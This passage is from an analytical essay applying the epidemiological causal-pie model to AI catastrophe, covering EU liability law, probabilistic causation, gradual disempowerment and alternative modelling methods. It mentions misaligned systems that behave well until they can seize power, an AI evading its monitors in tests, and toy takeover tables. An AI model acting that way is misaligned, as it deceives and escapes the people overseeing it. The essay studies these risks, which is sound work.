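Suppose a flaw in an AI agent's safeguards lets a criminal use the agent to alter a hospital's medication records, and a patient suffers an injury that costs €1 million. This is a small version of the misuse pie, with a malicious actor (A) and failed safeguards (S). The injury would not have happened if either had been absent, so both pass the but-for test and each has an attributable fraction of 100%.

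The criminal is clearly liable. The developer might argue that someone else's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but it is weak when the neglected precaution was meant to prevent that very crime. In 1948, for example, an English court held a decorator liable for a theft from a client's house that he had left unlocked.

In the European Union, the developer will have less room to argue. Directive 2024/2853 makes companies liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, to products that reach the market after that date. Two of its articles deal with combined causes:

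- **Article 12:** if two or more companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable.
- **Article 13:** a company's liability does not shrink or disappear because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. It may do so if the victim was at fault.

The directive's preamble applies the rule on third parties to someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. Both rules were already in the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, so the important change for AI developers is that the new directive explicitly covers software.

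If one company had developed the model and another had built the agent, and both were liable, the patient could claim the full €1 million from either. Article 12 does not cover the criminal, who is not part of the supply chain. National law governs the patient's claim against the criminal and any attempt by the developer to recover what it paid. The table's figures apply if there is a single developer and a court would assign 80% of the final cost to the criminal.

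| | Criminal | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable fraction | 100% | 100% |
| Most the patient can claim from each | €1 million | €1 million |
| Final cost if both can pay | €800,000 | €200,000 |
| Final cost if the criminal has no money | €0 | €1 million |

The patient can collect at most €1 million in total. The first two rows can each add up to twice the loss because they show what each party caused and could owe, while the last two add up to the loss because they show who ends up paying it.

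The patient would still have to prove that the system was defective. Safeguards that a determined criminal gets around are not necessarily defective, because the standard is the safety that people are entitled to expect. Proving that the flaw made the attack possible could also be difficult. The directive lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The directive covers injuries to individuals and damage to their property and data, but not the hospital's lost income.

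American courts have also faced an AI case with several defendants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of a lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used a chatbot made by Character Technologies. The judge also allowed claims against Google, which the mother said had made a component of the chatbot. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

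### Harm that no court could compensate

All these rules assume that victims, defendants and a court still exist after the harm. Human extinction would leave none of them. After an irreversible collapse there might be no working courts, and after permanent disempowerment a court might be unable to enforce its orders.

Suing before the harm occurs would not usually help. The House of Lords emphasized in *Barker* that people cannot claim damages for a risk that has not materialized, so someone who has breathed asbestos but is still healthy gets nothing under the *Fairchild* exception. Likewise, a company that exposed everyone to a small risk of extinction would owe no damages before the catastrophe, and no one would be alive to claim them afterward.

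Liability is also meant to make people careful in advance, but it does this poorly when the harm they could cause exceeds what they own. Suppose a company worth $1 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. The company can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected payment is $1 million, or 0.01% of the expected damage. Joint and several liability would not close the gap unless the other defendants could pay trillions.

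In a 2024 paper, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. Developers would pay for some of the catastrophic risk while they and the courts still existed. A court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which is much harder than measuring a loss that has occurred. The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, so it would do little about the misaligned systems Carlsmith describes, which behave well until they have a good chance of seizing power.

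## Where does the causal-pie model fail for AI catastrophe?

In the worked example, every component cause is either present or absent, and a complete pie always leads to a catastrophe. Epidemiologists make the same assumptions about disease, but these simplifications are harder to defend for AI. The assumptions that the components arise separately and that someone knows which pies exist are also harder to defend for AI.

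### When a complete pie only raises the risk

Suppose that a misaligned system with failed oversight (M and O) has only a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that good oversight would lower the chance to 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* states the strict view that if nothing determines that an event will occur, no other event can be part of a sufficient condition for it. On this view, M and O would not be slices of a pie, even with K and D present.

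The difference in risk is still well defined. In 100 such futures, we would expect 60 catastrophes if oversight failed and 20 if it were good, so the excess fraction for failed oversight is 40/60, or 67%. But whether good oversight would have prevented a particular catastrophe depends on how chance events would have turned out if oversight had been good.

| If oversight had been good | Catastrophes prevented, out of 60 | New catastrophes in the 40 safe futures | Net reduction |
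|---|---|---|---|
| Each future keeps the same luck | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Chance operates afresh | 48 | 8 | 40 |

In the second row, good oversight is like rolling the dice again, so catastrophe happens in a few futures that would otherwise have avoided it. If the world really is random, there may be no fact about which row is right.

James Robins and Sander Greenland studied this problem in 1989 for people who each have a probability of falling ill rather than a fixed outcome. They showed that epidemiologic data cannot reveal the probability that an exposure caused a case of disease, even on average, because that probability depends on unknown mechanisms and on how much people's background risks differ.

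Differences between futures matter in the same way. Suppose 20 of the 100 futures were certain to end in catastrophe regardless of oversight, and the other 80 had a 50% chance of catastrophe with failed oversight and no chance with good oversight. The expected totals would again be 60 catastrophes with failed oversight and 20 with good oversight. But good oversight would certainly have prevented every catastrophe in the second group and none in the first.

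VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, extended the pie model to outcomes that involve chance and proved that the tests for whether two causes belong to the same pie still work. One test is whether the risk with both causes exceeds the sum of the risks with each alone. It could not if nobody needed both causes, because everyone who fell ill with both would also have fallen ill with one of them alone. In Pearce and Greenland's lung cancer example, there are 35 cases per 1,000 people with both exposures, compared with 10 and 5 per 1,000 with each alone, so some pie must contain both.

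The same test applies to a forecaster's beliefs. In the worked example at q = 0.2, the risk is 100% with both misalignment and a malicious actor, and 20% with either alone. If each of those catastrophes had only a 60% chance of happening, the risks would be 60%, 12% and 12%, and the test would still detect the joint pie. At q = 0.8, the test would miss the joint pie because the separate risks add up to 160%.

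A defender of the original model can reply that apparent chance only stands for unknown slices. *Unraveling Causality* explains that epidemiologists usually include one slice for everything they have not specified. On this view, the 60% means that another component, such as a security flaw the system could exploit, is present in 60% of the futures. Much of what looks like chance in an AI forecast probably is ignorance of this kind. But the reply assumes hidden slices for which there may be no evidence, and it does not settle which row of the table is right, because that depends on whether the hidden slices would have been the same under good oversight.

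### Where to draw the line

Capability, the quality of oversight and society's dependence on AI all come in degrees. To include them in a causal pie, an analyst has to choose a threshold for each, as OpenAI does when it classes a model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical".

Suppose a misaligned system's capability and the strength of its oversight each have three levels, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The system takes over if its capability level is higher than its oversight level.

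| | Oversight 1 | Oversight 2 | Oversight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability 1** | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| **Capability 2** | Takeover | Safe | Safe |
| **Capability 3** | Takeover | Takeover | Safe |

For the same nine futures, the share of takeovers attributed to "dangerous capability" depends on how we define the capability and its removal. If it means level 2 or above, and removing it means going down to level 1, its share is 100%. If it means level 3 only, and removing it means going down to level 2, removing it prevents one takeover in three, so its share is 33%.

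The number of pies also depends on how many levels capability and oversight have. A capability of at least 2 with oversight of 1 guarantees a takeover, but this pie leaves out the takeover at capability 3 and oversight 2. A capability of 3 with oversight of at most 2 is also sufficient, but this pie leaves out the takeover at capability 2 and oversight 1. Describing all three takeovers requires both pies, so capability appears as two different slices. With ten levels there would be nine pies, and with a smooth scale no finite number would be enough. Rothman accepted a similar consequence for drugs and proposed a separate pie for each dose. That is accurate, but the pies are then no longer a simple way to describe the causes.

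We should instead ask how many takeovers a stated change in a cause's level would prevent. Lowering capability by one level would prevent two of the three takeovers, and so would strengthening oversight by one level. Each cause's share is two-thirds and the shares sum to 133%, so their sum can exceed 100% even when causes come in degrees.

This repair requires a scale that doesn't exist. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and how well people can govern them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only shorthand. A forecaster can still say what a particular improvement in oversight would achieve without rating it from 1 to 3.

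### Catastrophes without a last slice

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media and constant surveillance have destroyed trust, and insecure household devices give attackers a way into larger systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

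The causal-pie model can represent this story. The cyberattack is the last slice, and people would probably call it the cause, as they do with a light switch. The earlier damage is harder to assess. Suppose there are five kinds of damage, and the attack is fatal if at least three are present. The model then has ten pies, one for each set of three. If all five were present, removing any one or two of them would prevent nothing. Each would have an excess fraction of zero, like each of the four factories that poisoned the lake, so a government that assessed them one at a time would find none worth tackling.

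Kasirzadeh argues that regulators and researchers assess social harms and existential risks separately, which leaves blind spots where risks can build up. Kasirzadeh recommends that bodies monitoring different sectors share their data and watch for critical thresholds, but does not say how to set those thresholds. The "three out of five" figure above is invented, and there is no evidence from which to derive a real one.

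*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that doesn't need a trigger. As AI replaces human labor and thinking, people lose explicit means of control such as voting and consumer choice. They also lose the influence that comes from being needed by the economy and the state. The changes reinforce one another, and competition pushes companies and governments to continue. Chin sketches one version, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford basic necessities, and notes that no single event defines this kind of risk.

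Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing decisions to AI systems is not permanent disempowerment while people can still take them back. It may be impossible to say, even in hindsight, when people lost that ability.

The etiologic fraction is undefined if disempowerment has no moment of completion, because no pie is completed first. Calculating the excess fraction requires deciding how much lost influence counts as disempowerment. Suppose people's influence starts at 100 points. Over 60 years, job losses remove 40 points and automated government removes 20, leaving 40.

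| Disempowerment means a score below | Share due to job losses | Share due to automated government |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | 0% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% |

Without the job losses the score would be 80, and without automated government it would be 60. It is more useful to report the losses of 40 and 20 points than whether removing either process would prevent "disempowerment", which depends on the cutoff. But if the two processes reinforced each other, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, some of the lost points would be due to both, and the separate losses could again add up to more than the total loss.

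### Causes behind the slices

The worked example treats misalignment, failed oversight and failed safeguards as independent, but competition between developers could make all three more common. Gatto and Campbell handle shared causes like this by drawing the pies in tiers. The first tier contains the pies for the disease, and the second contains pies for the slices of the first.

Competition would be a component of several second-tier pies, combined with different other causes in each. It might lead to misalignment only if training had introduced a flaw that a hurried developer missed, and to failed oversight only if no law required monitoring.

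Suppose competition is strong in half of the 10,000 futures and weak in the rest, with these probabilities:

| | Strong competition | Weak competition |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (M) | 80% | 20% |
| Failed oversight (O) | 35% | 5% |
| Failed safeguards (S) | 35% | 5% |

Malicious actors are still present in half of the futures, regardless of how strong competition is. The averages match the worked example at q = 0.2, and there are still 3,500 catastrophes. Removing strong competition gives every future the probabilities in the last column.

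| Change | Catastrophes left | Prevented | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove strong competition | 1,250 | 2,250 | 64% |
| Remove misalignment | 1,000 | 2,500 | 71% |
| Remove both | 250 | 3,250 | 93% |

The 64% and the 71% overlap because competition causes much of its harm by producing misalignment. The Delphi study listed "competitive dynamics" and "misalignment" side by side, which makes them look like rival explanations. Some misalignment would remain without strong competition, because misalignment has other causes.

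An upstream cause is also one reason why learning that misalignment is absent differs from removing it. In this variation, only 5.5% of the futures without misalignment end in catastrophe, which would put misalignment's share at 84% instead of 71%. Those futures mostly have weak competition, and therefore better safeguards.

Gatto and Campbell distinguish two effects of a shared upstream cause. It causes confounding if it produces both the exposure and a slice of a pie that doesn't include the exposure. Competition does this by producing both misalignment and failed safeguards. If the shared cause links the other slices of the exposure's pie to slices of another pie, it doesn't bias the comparison between exposed and unexposed groups, but it makes more cases overdetermined. Competition does this too, by making oversight and safeguards fail in the same futures.

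### When harm leads to protection

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also notice what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and protesters have gone on hunger strike against its development. Jedlička therefore expects AI's effects to branch, stall or reverse, possibly through serious social conflict.

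The objection identifies a real gap, but resistance may not be enough. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries within a general decline, and describes a case where resistance makes things worse because governments respond to opposition to surveillance with more surveillance.

The causal-pie model handles feedback poorly because the same harm can contribute to one catastrophe and serve as a warning that prevents another. Suppose all 10,000 futures contain misaligned systems, and in half of them an early, visible failure leads governments to act, which lowers the chance of a later takeover from 40% to 10%. Takeovers would occur in 500 of the futures with a warning and 2,000 of the others, or 2,500 in total. A technique that prevented only the early failures would raise the total to 4,000, so the excess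 fraction for early failures is −60%. Cappelen and colleagues tell a similar story, in which the rescue of a small city led to a larger disaster.

Putting dates on the components solves part of the problem. "No visible failure by 2030" can be a component of a takeover pie, and "strong protection by 2035" can block that pie. But a long exchange between AI developers, governments and protesters would need a new set of components for every round.

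### Pies drawn from argument

Nobody can test causal pies for AI catastrophe against data, because there are no past cases. Even an apparent fit would prove little, because a flexible enough set of unknown slices can accommodate any pattern of risks. VanderWeele and Robins proved in 2009 that when an outcome and its direct causes are all yes-or-no variables, one can always complete the set of pies by adding unknown variables.

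*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* considers the pie model more important for clarifying concepts than for drawing conclusions from data, even in medicine, because the same effect is often consistent with several sets of mechanisms. The worked example uses the model to clarify concepts.

Evidence for one component of a causal pie does not establish the whole set. Sienicki and Sienicki require separate support for every step on a path to catastrophe. A test in which an AI system evades its monitors is evidence that oversight can fail, but it is much weaker evidence that failed oversight, misalignment, dangerous capability and weak defenses would together be enough for a catastrophe.

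The pies may also change over time or differ between countries. Jedlička expects the European Union's social protections and the Chinese government's control over its economy to produce different outcomes from the same technology. A factor that completes a pie in one country might have little effect in another.

Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, use pies to represent an assumption that statisticians call SUTVA. It requires that one person's exposure not affect another person's outcome, and that the exposure not come in several versions with different effects. Vaccination violates the first requirement because vaccinated people also protect others.

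The first part, that units do not affect each other, holds in the worked example because the units are imagined futures. It fails if the units are companies, because one developer's withdrawal could change how the others behave. The second part, that a condition does not cover versions with different risks, is a problem in both cases. If one way of aligning AI systems makes misuse easier and another does not, "no misalignment" covers two versions with different risks.

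### What could replace the pies

A causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, can include upstream causes, chance and variables with many levels. In VanderWeele and Robins's 2009 paper, each variable depends on the variables whose arrows point to it and on its own random term. Forecasting with such a graph requires choosing the arrows and specifying how each variable depends on its causes. With the six causes in the worked example, that could mean 64 probabilities of catastrophe, one for each combination. The graph cannot contain loops, so feedback still requires separate variables for different dates.

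Multi-state models describe movement between conditions over time, so they suit gradual loss of control. An analyst has to list the possible states and estimate the rate of every transition. Suppose control begins to erode at a rate of 4% a year, and eroding control becomes permanently lost at 2% a year. The chance of permanent loss within 50 years is 40% if people never recover control. It falls to 25% if they recover eroding control at a rate of 6% a year, and to 18% at 12%. The model doesn't require any slice to arrive last, and it can measure the benefit of recovery. But the analyst still has to define "permanently lost", and these rates are invented, like the probabilities in the worked example.

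Simulations can include many companies, governments and citizens who respond to each other. The modeler must supply starting conditions and a rule for how each of them behaves. *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling* uses the example of a driver, Alison, to illustrate the comparison that all such methods try to make. Alison turns left at a fork and arrives late for work. She thinks that turning right would have been quicker, but she cannot drive both ways at once. A modeler can simulate both journeys with the same chance events. The result shows which way is quicker under the model's rules, but the other way may be quicker on the real road.

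| Method | What it handles better than pies | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Degrees, chance and upstream causes | The arrows, and how each variable depends on its causes |
| Multi-state model | Gradual decline and recovery | The states, and the rate of each transition |
| Simulation | Feedback between people and institutions | Starting conditions, and rules for everyone's behavior |

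Kasirzadeh recommends simulating how AI's harms accumulate and checking the models against history and controlled experiments. Such checks could test a model's predictions of how quickly governments respond to an accident or how distrust spreads after a blackout, but not its predictions about the final step to an irreversible collapse.
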